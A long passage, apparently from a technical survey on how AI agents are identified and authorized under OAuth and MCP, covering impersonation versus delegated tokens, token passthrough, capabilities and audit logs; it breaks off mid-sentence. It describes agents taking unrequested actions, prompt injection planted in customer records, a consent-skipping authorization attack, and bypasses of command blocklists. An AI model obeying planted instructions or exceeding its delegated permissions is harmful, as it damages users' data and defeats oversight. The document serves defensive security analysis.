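The on-behalf-of-user draft by Senarath and Dissanayaka leaves the signing to the authorization server and ties Alice's approval to a named agent. The process can start with the agent giving its identifier to the application, which tries to call the database. If the database returns an error for a missing token or permission, the application asks for Alice's consent and tries again with the new token.

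The draft's sample token identifies the user as `user-456` in `sub`, the application by its identifier in `azp`, and the agent as `actor-finance-v1` in `act`. The draft treats the agent as separate from the client application because one application can ask for consent on behalf of several agents.

In the first version of Senarath's design, from May 2025, the agent exchanged the authorization code for the token. In the August version, the application exchanges the code, calls the database and may pass the result back to the agent. The agent proves its identity when the authorization server issues the token, but the application sends the requests. A faulty or dishonest application could therefore send the database a request under the agent's name that the agent never asked for.

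Auth0, a company that sells login systems, already issues tokens that identify agents. A developer links an agent to a registered client, and tokens issued to that client then carry the agent's identity. Auth0's documentation puts it in different places depending on how the client obtained the token:

| How the client obtains the token | `sub` | `act` |
|---|---|---|
| The agent authenticates as itself | the agent | (absent) |
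| A user logs in through the agent's client | the user | the agent |
| The agent exchanges a token that the user obtained elsewhere | the user | the agent, with the original application nested inside |

A service that assumes `sub` is always a person will mishandle the first kind of token. Auth0 warns developers to check for this assumption before they turn on the labels that mark each party as a user or an AI agent. Auth0 takes those labels from McGuinness's Actor Profile but derives the agent's name from its link to a registered client, which is close to Warren's view of identity. If a vendor ran a thousand copies of an agent under that client, the documented `act` claim would be the same for all of them.

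### Software or running instance?

Users giving consent and investigators tracing an action need different kinds of name. Alice can approve a product called `tidy-assistant`, but she can't approve a sub-agent that won't exist until 02:00. After an export, the company may need to identify that specific sub-agent. A workable system probably has to ask for consent to the software and add the instance's name when it issues the token. McGuinness's agent-instance draft works roughly this way.

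*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the OAuth working group and WIMSE, the IETF's group on workload identity, held in San Francisco in November 2026 during the IETF's 127th meeting. Participants examined the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers, but Flanagan reports no decision. According to Flanagan, the community has not always distinguished precisely between the identity of a piece of software and that of a particular instance. Flanagan also asks what a service needs to know about a subagent, and warns against assuming that everyone involved needs every answer. A service can sometimes establish that an agent has authority without learning who gave it.

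Both groups had raised the issue before. At a WIMSE meeting in June, speakers argued that agents are workloads and so need stable, verifiable identifiers (IETF minutes, 2026). Two days earlier, George Fletcher told the OAuth group that he had found 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, more than he could process (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026). He called for a delegation mechanism more capable than `sub` and `act.sub`. Bjorn Hjelm objected that people were proposing solutions without agreeing on the problem.

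Discussion at the IETF doesn't make a proposal a standard, as Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reminds readers. None of the drafts in this section had become one by early December 2026:

| Draft | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Actor Profile (McGuinness) | 30 April 2026 | individual draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless revised |
| AI Agent Instance Profile (McGuinness) | 4 July 2026 | individual draft, expires 5 January 2027 |
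| On-behalf-of-user extension (Senarath and Dissanayaka) | 25 August 2025 | individual draft, expired 26 February 2026 |
| Delegated AI agent profile (Kumar) | 30 August 2026 | individual draft, expires 3 March 2027 |
| Workload Authorization Grant (Campbell) | 2 November 2026 | individual draft, expires 6 May 2027 |
| Client ID Metadata Document (Parecki and Smith) | 2 November 2026 | OAuth working group draft, expires 6 May 2027 |

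The OAuth working group has adopted only the last of these, which identifies applications and leaves open which running agent made a request.

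## Why early agents mostly impersonate their users

Somebody has to register an agent to give it its own name, decide what it may do and make sure the service can read the name. An agent that uses its user's existing credential needs none of this. That difference explains most early impersonation, although few studies have measured how common impersonation is.

### Credentials within the agent's reach

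A browser agent gets its authority from the browser's session cookies. In Alice's own browser, it inherits the cookies of every website where she is logged in. An agent in a separate browser, perhaps on a vendor's computer, starts without her cookies and has to ask her to log in. The website then issues a new cookie, which also identifies Alice. South considers the actions of agents like OpenAI's Operator, which worked through websites' visual interfaces, nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

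A coding agent gets its authority from the developer's computer. Suppose Carol, a programmer at Alice's company, logs in to a cloud provider through its command-line tool. The tool saves a credential on her computer so she doesn't have to log in for every command. A coding agent that runs commands under her account can run the same tool with the same credential, so the cloud provider treats the agent's requests as Carol's.

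*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists the credentials an agent can reach among the basic resources that security measures have to protect. For example, a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, since patched, allowed a malicious code repository to extract data, including Anthropic API keys, before the user had confirmed that she trusted the repository.

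A local tool server, meaning an MCP server on the user's own machine, often reads its credential from a settings file. Suppose Carol wants her AI application to file bug reports on the site where her company keeps its code:

1. Carol logs in to the site and creates a personal access token, a long string that a program can use in place of her password.
2. She pastes the token into the AI application's settings file, next to the command that starts the tool server.
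3. When the application opens, it starts the tool server and gives it the token as an environment variable, a named value that a program receives at start-up.
4. Carol asks for a bug report. The model chooses the server's tool for creating one, and the application sends the server a text message with the details. The message needs no credential, because the application started the server itself.
5. The server turns the message into a web request and attaches Carol's token.
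6. The site looks up the token, finds Carol's account, checks her permissions and publishes the report under her name.

The agent never proves its own identity. The site could distinguish the agent's requests if Carol made a token only for this server and the site logged which token each request used, but she can paste one token into several programs.

The earliest MCP examples encouraged this arrangement. Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* reports that almost all the sample servers released with the protocol relied on simple, long-lived credentials. The GitHub and GitLab servers took personal access tokens, and the Postgres server took a username and password. The official examples later improved, but by then thousands of developers had copied the pattern. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* cites one directory whose list of MCP servers grew from 714 in January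 2025 to 16,098 in July.

Some developers had little choice. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth, so users have to supply long-term API keys instead.

### Services with room for only one name

Even if a developer wants to identify the agent separately from the user, the service may provide no way to do so. A database login has only one username, and a personal access token identifies only one account.

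A company can put a gateway in front of such a service. South describes one that exchanges a detailed agent token for the plain API key that the older service expects. The gateway can log both Alice and her assistant, but the service receives only the key.

An OAuth token can name both the user and the agent, but a token exchange produces impersonation by default because the actor token is optional. To get such a composite token, the agent normally needs its own credential, the developer has to send it, and the authorization server has to support the `act` claim.

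### MCP's missing second step

MCP's authorization rules mainly cover calls from the AI application to the MCP server, not calls from the server to a service behind it, such as the customer database.

Even those rules arrived gradually, and developers took time to adopt them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace their history in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. The first release, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth, and the June revision required servers to check that each token was intended for them. In January 2026, Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed? Authentication and authorization in Model Context Protocol* (2026) still described the June version as more widely implemented than the November 2025 version that followed it.

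The easiest way for an MCP server to call the database is to forward the token it received from the assistant. MCP forbids this practice, called token passthrough, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains why. If the database accepts the same token, an assistant can call the database directly and avoid any limit the MCP server sets on how many records each assistant can request. The MCP server may also be unable to read a token that another system issued, so it can't distinguish one assistant from another. The database's log may then attribute the requests to a source other than the MCP server that sent them.

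Passthrough also makes stolen tokens more useful. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one service can use the token at the others. A thief can also send a stolen token through an MCP server that doesn't check it, using the server as a relay to copy data.

The ban remains in the current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, which Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) describes as the largest revision since launch. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not pass on the tokens it receives. To call the service behind it, the server may act as an OAuth client and use a separate token from that service's authorization server. These rules don't specify whether the separate token should name the agent, or what to do when the service doesn't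 support OAuth.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes six changes to authorization in this version of MCP. They concern how a client finds the right authorization server, checks who issued a reply, declares its application type, keeps its credentials for different servers separate, requests more permissions, and obtains refresh tokens. None provides a standard method for the MCP server's own call to the database.

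In November 2025, a developer writing as peteski22 complained in *MCP's identity crisis* that the protocol forbade passthrough without a standard alternative, and that even official implementations couldn't follow the rule. This complaint is too strong where the outside service supports OAuth, because the MCP server can ask the user for a separate authorization. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 OAuth-based servers they tested connected to outside services this way. South describes a proposed MCP feature, URL mode, that would let a server send the user to a web page to approve such access. But if the outside service accepts only API keys, the server still has to use one.

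A separate OAuth authorization can hide the assistant too. Some MCP servers use one fixed `client_id` at the outside service for every assistant that connects. The service can then identify Alice and the MCP server, but not her assistant.

An attacker can exploit that shared `client_id`. When Alice first approves the MCP server, the outside service's authorization server may leave a cookie in her browser to record her consent. The attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, using a redirect address he controls, and sends Alice a link that starts another authorization. When she opens it, the authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The MCP server then sends an authorization code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can reach the outside service as Alice. MCP therefore requires these servers to get the user's consent for each new client before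 sending the user to the outside service's authorization server.

### The incentives to borrow

If the agent borrows Carol's token, nobody has to register a new application or wait for an administrator to approve an account. Her permissions already work, even if they exceed what the agent needs. Borrowing the token can also let the agent use websites that block agents that identify themselves.

Survey data suggest that credentials take real effort to set up. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals about agents' access. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the resulting report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), 23% of respondents said authentication for a typical agent took one to three days of work, 20% said four to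 ten days and 7% said more than ten. Another 17% said less than a day, and 32% didn't know. Baron suggests that several days of work could make shared accounts and inherited permissions attractive shortcuts. The survey didn't compare the time needed for borrowed and separate credentials, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

*Experiences with Model Context Protocol Servers for Science and High Performance Computing* (2025) describes how a research team connected agents to Globus, a set of research services that relies on OAuth. With hosted MCP servers, the team would have had to pass tokens securely, refresh them and keep adjusting their permissions. Instead, the team ran the servers in each user's own environment, with a program that handled logins and requested permissions when necessary. The agents still used OAuth, so running a tool server locally doesn't require pasting a permanent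 key into a file.

Consent screens are another drawback. South imagines a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget. The agent makes hundreds of calls within seconds. If each sensitive call needed approval, she would soon approve them without reading. Rashidi describes a similar problem with access to files. The designers of YoloFS, an experimental file system for agents, reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. They found that users routinely had to choose between unrestricted access and constant interruptions.

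A single consent screen for a named agent would avoid most of these interruptions, which come mainly from asking the user about each action. A company could also ask about each action with an agent that impersonates its user. But an agent that borrows the user's cookie or token doesn't need a consent screen at all.

### How common is impersonation?

South's October 2025 white paper found that "agents often act indistinguishably from users". It gave browser agents as an example and added that services often log an agent's API calls as if the user had made them. It also noted that typical MCP workflows weren't designed for an agent acting on behalf of an identified user. Specialists in digital identity contributed to the paper and were well placed to judge current practice, but they did not count agents or requests. WorkOS, which sells login systems, supported the lead editor's time.

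Two other studies of how MCP servers authenticate mainly concern the credentials that servers use to reach the services behind them. Skverer, of the security company Astrix, collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and used a language model to classify their README files, which introduce a program and explain how to install it. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server. Popular repositories were overrepresented, and the model classified 26.4% of servers as "unknown". Astrix sells products for managing such credentials, and it published the results together with a tool for protecting them. *From REST to MCP* (2025) examined 87 servers that make existing web services available to agents.

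Two later studies measured what remote servers require of the programs that call them. Zhou and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, found 28,715 possible servers through two search engines for internet-connected systems. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 by hand, and only one wasn't an MCP server. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers open to the internet.

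| Study | Call measured | Static keys or tokens | OAuth | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | server to outside service | 53% | 8.5% | no comparable figure |
| *From REST to MCP* | server to outside service | 48.3% API keys, 17.2% bearer tokens | 10.3% | no comparable figure |
| Zhou and colleagues | application to server | 29.0% | 30.5% | 40.6% |
| *Exposed by Design* | application to server | most of the rest, together with no authentication | 8.2% | see previous column |

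Skverer's study and Zhou's measured different calls, so the rise from 8.5% in the first to 30.5% in the second is not evidence that OAuth use more than tripled. The results of the two studies of remote servers also differ widely, probably because the studies selected servers differently.

None of these figures measures how often agents impersonate users. A personal access token makes the agent look like its owner, but an API key may not belong to a particular person, and Skverer's 53% includes both. An OAuth token can name only the user or both the user and the agent. A server with no authentication can't identify its callers. Zhou and colleagues found one such server connected to a company's customer records. The company intended it for internal use, but anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

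Surveys come closer to the question, but they rely on what security staff know about their own companies. Baron asked how an agent's identity usually appears when it performs an action:

| Identity that the agent uses | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
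| Unsure | 12% |

The total exceeds 100% because many organizations use several methods. Only the 31% figure clearly describes agents that impersonate people. An agent in a shared service account is hard to distinguish from other programs that use the account, but it doesn't look like Alice. The survey counted organizations, so a company with one agent counted as much as a company with a thousand. It therefore doesn't show that most agents borrow an identity, as Baron's heading states. The report concludes that "no single model dominates".

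The survey's best-known finding is that 68% of respondents could not "very clearly" distinguish AI agents' actions from those of humans. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) takes its title from this finding, but some of those respondents may still have been able to distinguish the two fairly well. Of all respondents, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action to its initiator or context.

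In September and October 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals for Strata, another company that sells identity software. Strata reported that 44% said agents authenticate with static API keys, 43% with usernames and passwords, and 35% with shared service accounts. A username and password could belong to an employee or to an account made for the agent, so these answers don't show how many agents impersonated a person either.

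The claim that early agents mostly impersonate their users therefore rests more on expert judgment, and on how browsers, command-line tools and settings files work, than on counts. The surveys show that impersonation is common in companies, but they provide little information about people who use agents at home, where the user's own account is often the only one available.

### Signs of change

Newer tools remove some of the reasons for agents to borrow a user's identity. South reports that Microsoft, Okta and other vendors have begun to offer products that give agents their own managed identities. In Baron's survey, 45% of respondents chose clearer separation between agents and people as one of the improvements that would most help them use more agents safely.

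Companies can also approve an AI application centrally, through Cross App Access. WorkOS gives the example of Eric, who connects an AI application to the project-management service Asana. Under the older arrangement, his company's login system recorded that Eric had signed in to Asana, but not that an AI application could now act as him there. With Cross App Access, Eric signs in to the application through the company. The application requests access to Asana's MCP server from the login system, which checks the company's policy before issuing a short-lived signed statement. The application exchanges the statement for an access token, and Eric doesn't have to approve another consent screen.

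According to Enterprise AI World's *The Agentic AI Foundation Updates Core Features of the Model Context Protocol*, the 2026 update also lets a company's login system decide who can reach its MCP servers. Once an administrator has set it up, an identified application can be as convenient for Eric as a borrowed credential. But this covers only the application's access to the MCP server. If that server calls another service with a static key, the other service may still be unable to identify Eric's agent.

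## Does naming the agent limit what it can do?

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, list a first requirement for agent systems: an agent should have its own identity instead of impersonating its user, and should act only with a user's delegation. Safety is one reason to want this. A database that can tell Alice's assistant from Alice can refuse the assistant things that it allows her. For the 02:00 export, the argument has four premises:

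1. The database can see that the assistant is making the request.
2. The database applies a rule to the assistant.
3. The rule permits less than Alice's own rights do.
4. The harmful act is one that the rule forbids.

If all four conditions hold, delegation prevents an export that impersonation would have allowed. But a composite token supplies only the first. If the database only logs the `act` claim, the export still succeeds, as in the earlier two-by-two table.

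The other premises can also be false. A company may let agents do whatever their users can do, which Ibrahim and Li call "full delegation" and equate with classical impersonation. Or the rule may forbid exports but allow ordinary edits, which can also do harm. For example, an assistant that can correct postcodes may also be able to overwrite every customer's phone number.

### Intersecting the user's and the agent's permissions

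One way to satisfy the third premise is to let the agent do only what both it and its user may do. Suppose the company has granted these permissions at the database:

- Alice: `U = {read, write, export}`
- The assistant: `A = {read, write, purge}`
- The assistant acting for Alice: `U ∩ A = {read, write}`

The assistant has `purge`, which deletes records permanently, because the company also runs the assistant every night for its own cleanup job. When the assistant works for Alice, the database refuses an export, even though Alice has that right, because `export` is not in A. The database also refuses a purge because `purge` is not in U, so Alice can't use the assistant to delete records permanently.

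This also solves the earlier problem of Bob, who could ask an agent with its own broad account for data on southern customers that he isn't allowed to see. If the token identifies both Bob and the agent, the database can return only the data on northern customers, which both are allowed to read.

Ibrahim and Li compute a version of this intersection at each request. An agent can open a folder only if somebody with access to the folder has delegated to the agent, directly or through other agents, and the agent has a live session in the part of the organization that the folder belongs to. In their example, a user who can view an engineering folder delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent loses access when the hour ends, or earlier if somebody removes its session.

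Chains of agents complicate the calculation. Suppose the assistant passes part of the job to a reporting agent whose permissions are `{read, export}`. The intersection of all three parties' permissions is `{read}`. But under Jones and colleagues' rule that earlier actors don't count, the database would intersect Alice's permissions with only the reporting agent's and get `{read, export}`. The assistant could then obtain an export by asking the reporting agent for it, unless the authorization server had left `export` out of the new token's scope.

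Wei and Xiong (2026) avoid this in *Access Control for Agentic AI* by defining delegation so that each step can only remove permissions or add conditions. If every step follows this rule and the service checks every request against the resulting grant, no agent in the chain can exceed the first grant.

An intersection of permissions still doesn't limit how much agents do in total. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates to two others. Each of those also has permission to buy one item, and together they buy two. To prevent this, agents must reserve a purchase in a shared record before making it.

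### A narrow impersonation token can be safer

The authorization server can also apply the intersection, because it can usually identify which program is asking for a token. It can work out `U ∩ A`, write the result into the scope, and leave out the assistant's name. The database then enforces the agent's limit without identifying the agent. So the first premise isn't strictly necessary, although whoever sets the limit still has to know about the agent.

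Suppose Alice only wants a summary of one customer's history. The assistant could receive a composite token with `read`, `write` and `export` that lasts an hour, or an impersonation token with only `read` that lasts a minute. A planted instruction in the customer's record then tries to misuse the token:

| Planted instruction | Composite token, no rule for agents | Composite token, database refuses exports by agents | Impersonation token |
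|---|---|---|---|
| Export the full list | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Overwrite a phone number | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Read another customer's record | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds within the minute |

The impersonation token is the safest of the three here because the authorization server left out permissions that the job didn't need. Leaving them out would also make the token safer if it were stolen.

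Naming the agent can limit it more than a narrow scope does when a job needs `write`. If that permission covers both postcodes and bank details, the scope can't allow changes to one and block changes to the other, but a database that recognizes the assistant can refuse its changes to bank details. The database's owner can also add such a rule while tokens are already in use. A company can get both kinds of protection by issuing composite tokens with narrow scopes.

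### The confused deputy

A correctly identified program with valid permissions can still do harm if someone else chooses how it uses them. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing file was in SYSX too. When one user gave the billing file's name for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the billing data.

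The operating system had identified the compiler correctly. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a particular file, so in effect it had the combined permissions of both.

Limiting the compiler to the intersection of its own permissions and the user's would have protected the billing file, which the user had no right to change. But the compiler could no longer have collected statistics, because users had no right to change the statistics file either. A program that does some work for its user and some for its owner needs different permissions for each. Alice's assistant has the same problem if it keeps a work log that Alice isn't allowed to edit.

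Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a resource and permit the holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

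### Prompt injection and valid authority

Prompt injection can make an agent a more troublesome confused deputy than Hardy's compiler. The compiler did what its programmers wrote, and the attacker only chose the file. An attacker who plants text in a customer record can influence both which action the assistant takes and what it targets.

Suppose the notes on one customer include an instruction to change the contact address on another account, and the assistant obeys. The database receives an accurate token, which identifies Alice and `tidy-agent-12` and has a scope that includes `write`. Both have permission to make the change, so the database makes it. *AI Identity* notes that a credential verifying what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*".

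Wei and Xiong prove a limit on this kind of attack. In their model, text that an agent reads can influence which permitted effects occur, but it can't add new ones. If a grant lets an agent send a summary to one named person, and an attacker plants an instruction to send a copy to a second person, the check before sending blocks the copy. If the user had approved both recipients, the attacker could have the summary sent to either. The proof assumes that the system has an accurate description of what each tool call can do, and that every effect passes through a check. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that the first assumption is hard to meet for outside services, and they have not measured their design in deployment.

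The limit can also be lost between the user's approval and the service's check. Zhou and Zhang describe a policy that correctly permits sending one summary to one recipient. The system turns it into a credential that permits sending mail. The mail service checks that the credential is valid and will then deliver anything to anyone. Adding the agent's name to the credential would not restore the restriction to one recipient. The service must receive that restriction, or another component must enforce it before the request arrives.

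### The case for capabilities

Some security researchers think permissions should not be derived from identity at all. They mainly criticize the access control list, which a service keeps for each resource to record who may use it. Their criticism still applies if the list names `tidy-agent-12` as well as Alice, because permissions still depend on identity.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) make the case perhaps best in *Capability Myths Demolished*. With a list, a request names a resource, and the system separately looks up what the requester may do. Anyone who can get a name into the request can therefore direct the requester's authority at the resource it names. The paper calls authority "ambient" if a program uses it without selecting it, as when a door opens automatically for an authorized person. A program that can't select which authority it uses can't restrict each permission to its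 intended purpose. With capabilities, whoever wants the program to use a resource must supply the permission along with the request.

Lists also suit principals that change slowly, such as employees, because administrators have to know the names on them. Capability systems can treat each running program as a separate party, because a program that starts another passes on some of its own capabilities. This seems well suited to agents that start short-lived helpers, since nobody would have to register the helpers.

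Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009) goes further, arguing that access control lists can't make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the system loses necessary information as messages pass between them. An agent's request often involves at least four principals: the user, the agent, the service and whoever wrote the text the agent read. Even a composite token omits the writer of that text.

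In the mailing-list discussion *Relevant to the recent thread*, Karp (2025) describes a familiar history in which designers start with identity, discover they need delegation, try to achieve it through impersonation, and then add "another epicycle" when that causes problems. The `act` claim could be one of those epicycles.

In a capability design for Alice's job, she might select 300 suspected duplicates, and the database would give the assistant 300 references, each permitting changes to one record. A planted note could mention the export function or a customer outside the batch, but the assistant would have no reference to either. Like a capability, an ordinary OAuth token works for whoever holds it. But a token with `customers:write` covers every customer, and the request identifies the particular record separately.

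This account of how to limit an agent is persuasive, but the method doesn't prevent prompt injection. The note could still lead the assistant to damage any of the 300 records. An assistant with many capabilities could also use the wrong one. Miller, Yee and Shapiro warn that a program that tries every capability it has until one works can become a confused deputy again.

Alice may not know in advance which records the job involves, either. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often discovers what it needs only after it starts. They suggest authorizing a limited search first and asking the user separately about any further access. That would reduce the risk, but it would also bring back some of the interruptions that borrowed credentials help avoid.

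### Horton: adding names to capabilities

Traditional capabilities work for anyone who holds them, so critics objected that a capability system can't record who was responsible for an action. Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007) answer this objection in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* with a protocol called Horton.

Suppose Alice's software can reach both the assistant and the database, and she wants the assistant to reach the database too. Horton would work roughly as follows:

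1. Alice's software asks the database to create a new access point for the assistant.
2. The database creates one and labels it with the assistant's identity. It will hold the assistant responsible for requests that arrive there.
3. The database seals the access point in a package that only the assistant can open, and returns the package to Alice's software.
4. Alice's software passes the package to the assistant.
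5. The assistant opens it through an exchange that only the real database can complete, and labels its own end of the connection with the database's identity.

The sealing prevents two kinds of fraud. Without it, Alice could use the assistant's access point herself and let the assistant take the blame. The exchange in step 5 stops her from giving the assistant a fake access point that appears to come from the database.

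Alice could instead give the assistant her own access. The database would then assign her responsibility for whatever the assistant did, much as it does under impersonation. Even with Horton, the database should assign responsibility to the assistant instead of Alice only if there is reason to believe that the two are independent, because "the assistant" could otherwise be another name for Alice.

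Horton can be added between existing programs without changing them, and its designers published versions in two programming languages.

Karp later commented in *A thought on principals* (2025) that assigning responsibility is more direct when the capabilities are certificates. Signed tokens for agents are closer to certificates than to the object references Horton was built for.

Miller, Donnelley and Karp also explain what names are good for by distinguishing proactive controls, which limit damage in advance, from reactive controls, which suspend whoever caused it. Reactive controls work well only if proactive controls have already limited attackers to repairable damage. A wiki can let strangers edit its pages because they can't alter the page history, so an editor can restore a vandalized page and block the vandal. The company can correct a wrong postcode in the same way, but it can't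 retrieve an exported customer list.

### What tests have shown

Tests of agent access control mostly measure the effects of narrower permissions and better checks. Rashidi describes the Open Agent Passport, which checks a policy before each tool call. With a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%. That result assumes the attacker can't compromise the checking system.

The policies people write in practice are often much weaker. Rashidi also describes ShellSieve, a program that uses a language model to look for ways around lists of forbidden commands, then tries them in a sandbox. Its developers tested 1,709 such lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. In terms of the four premises, these agents had a rule, but the harmful act could take a form the rule didn't cover.

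In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tested a similar problem with coding agents, assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. Many real attacks succeed because a check approves a name that leads somewhere unexpected. For example, six coding assistants wrote to what looked like a project file but was a link to a file in the user's home directory, and their approval dialogs showed only the link's name. Commey's system, ZTAC, finds the actual file or program first, decides whether to allow access to it, and checks again when it is used.

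Commey ran 74 attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents, and judged each by its actual effects, such as changes to files:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| A list of permitted tools | 66 |
| The list plus a typical sandbox for commands | 56 |
| ZTAC | 2 |

ZTAC held another 14 attacks for a person to review, so its result depends partly on careful reviewers. It completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. Commey designed both the defence and the attacks, so an independent set of attacks might find more gaps. Still, the difference between 56 and 2 is large. Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to an address that the policy allowed, so the fourth premise failed.

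Each agent in ZTAC has a name and signs its requests with its own key, which prevents one agent from acting as another. But the name alone doesn't determine whether a request is safe, and Commey's results don't isolate the effect of naming. Ibrahim and Li proved properties of their intersection rule and measured how much time it adds, but they didn't measure how much harm it prevents.

Agents can also exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and found no access-control paper in the review that addressed this behaviour. The assistant that exports the customer list as a backup would be a more serious example.

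Ordinary tests can miss such risks because an agent may never use its excess permissions. The assistant passes if it merges every duplicate correctly, even if its token also permits exports. Zhou and Zhang recommend also testing which unauthorized effects remain possible after a successful run. For Alice's assistant, that means trying the export with its own token and checking that the database rejects the request.

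## What an audit log can prove

If the database's permissions don't stop the 02:00 export, the company has to work out afterwards who was behind it. Attribution means connecting an act to the people and programs behind it, and it involves three separate questions:

- Whose authority did the request use?
- Which software sent it?
- Whose instruction caused it?

The person whose authority a request uses, the agent that sends it, and the source of the instruction can all be different. If text planted in a customer record led Alice's assistant to export the customer list, the request used Alice's authority, the assistant sent it, and the instruction came from whoever wrote the text. An investigator who looks only at Alice's name in the log will blame the wrong person.

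### Three log lines for one export

Depending on the credential it received, the database might write any of these lines (all values invented):

```
Impersonation     02:00:14  export customers  ok  sub=alice-4471
client_id only    02:00:14  export customers  ok  sub=alice-4471  client_id=tidy-assistant
Composite token   02:00:14  export customers  ok  sub=alice-4471  act=tidy-agent-12
```

| Log line | Whose authority? | Which software? | Whose instruction? |
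|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Alice's | unknown | unknown |
| `client_id` only | Alice's | the registered application | unknown |
| Composite token | Alice's | the agent that the authorization server identified | unknown |

The impersonation line fits all four explanations of the export, from Alice doing it herself to a thief using a copied token. Most readers would conclude that Alice exported the list, and nothing in the log would help her show otherwise. The log wouldn't help the company much either, because if Alice did export the list herself, she could blame the assistant.

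Composite tokens can also make log lines without an agent's name more informative. If every agent has to use a composite token, a line with only `alice-4471` is fairly good evidence that no agent was involved. That inference fails if even one agent can still use Alice's browser session or a token saved on her laptop. If a company leaves those routes open, composite tokens will still improve its record of the agents that use them, but lines with only Alice's ID will be about as ambiguous as before.

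None of the three lines shows whose instruction caused the export. The company could get better evidence by asking Alice to approve that particular act. South recommends the Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) standard for agents that work while the user is away. The agent asks the authorization server for approval, the server sends a prompt to Alice's phone, and the agent does other work until she answers. The prompt can include a message describing the action. If Alice approved "export all customers" at 01:58, she would find it hard to argue that the assistant had acted without her. Her approval wouldn't prove that the export was her idea, though, and it would be weaker evidence if the agent had described the action misleadingly.

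### Getting the agent's name into the log

In the white paper, South makes the usual argument that delegation helps auditing. When services log agents' calls as the user's, South says, the result is "a black hole for accountability and forensics". With a delegated credential, the component that checks each request can "unambiguously record" who authorized an action and which agent instance performed it.

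An audit log unambiguously identifies the agent that acted only if the service records the actor, the recorded name always refers to the same single agent, and the agent named in the token is the one that sent the request.

The claims in a token disappear after the request unless the service saves them. A database with one "user" column in its log may read `act`, apply a rule to it and then record only Alice. If the database also records the token's serial number, the company can look up which program received that token in the authorization server's records. The same lookup works for an impersonation token that the assistant obtained under its own registration, so `act` is helpful but not essential in that case. The lookup can't identify the assistant if it used Alice's cookie or a token issued to another program.

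South doesn't name the services that log agents as users. Support for `act` in a login product such as Auth0's doesn't show how a service logs agents, because the service that receives the token keeps its own log. A company can test this by sending the service a harmless request with a composite token and searching its log for the agent's name.

A name in the log is also less useful if the agent behind it changes. By the time anyone investigates, `tidy-agent-12` may have a new model, different standing instructions and an extra tool. South wants agent identities to include the model, version and capabilities, so that services can adjust access according to risk. An investigator also needs these details, as they were at 02:00.

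*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) suggests remote attestation for this purpose. The environment where the agent runs produces signed evidence about its software and configuration, and a separate verifier compares the evidence with known good values. Attaching the result to the log entry would help the company establish which version of the assistant was running, but it wouldn't explain why the model exported the list.

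### Checking that the named agent sent the request

If a thief copies a composite token that is also a bearer token, the database will accept the thief's export request and log it with `act=tidy-agent-12`. The company may then shut down that agent and spend days looking for a prompt injection that never happened. With an impersonation token, the log would not have identified any software, so it would not have named the wrong agent.

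Proof-of-possession binding prevents this by tying the token to a cryptographic key. One common method, called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), works as follows:

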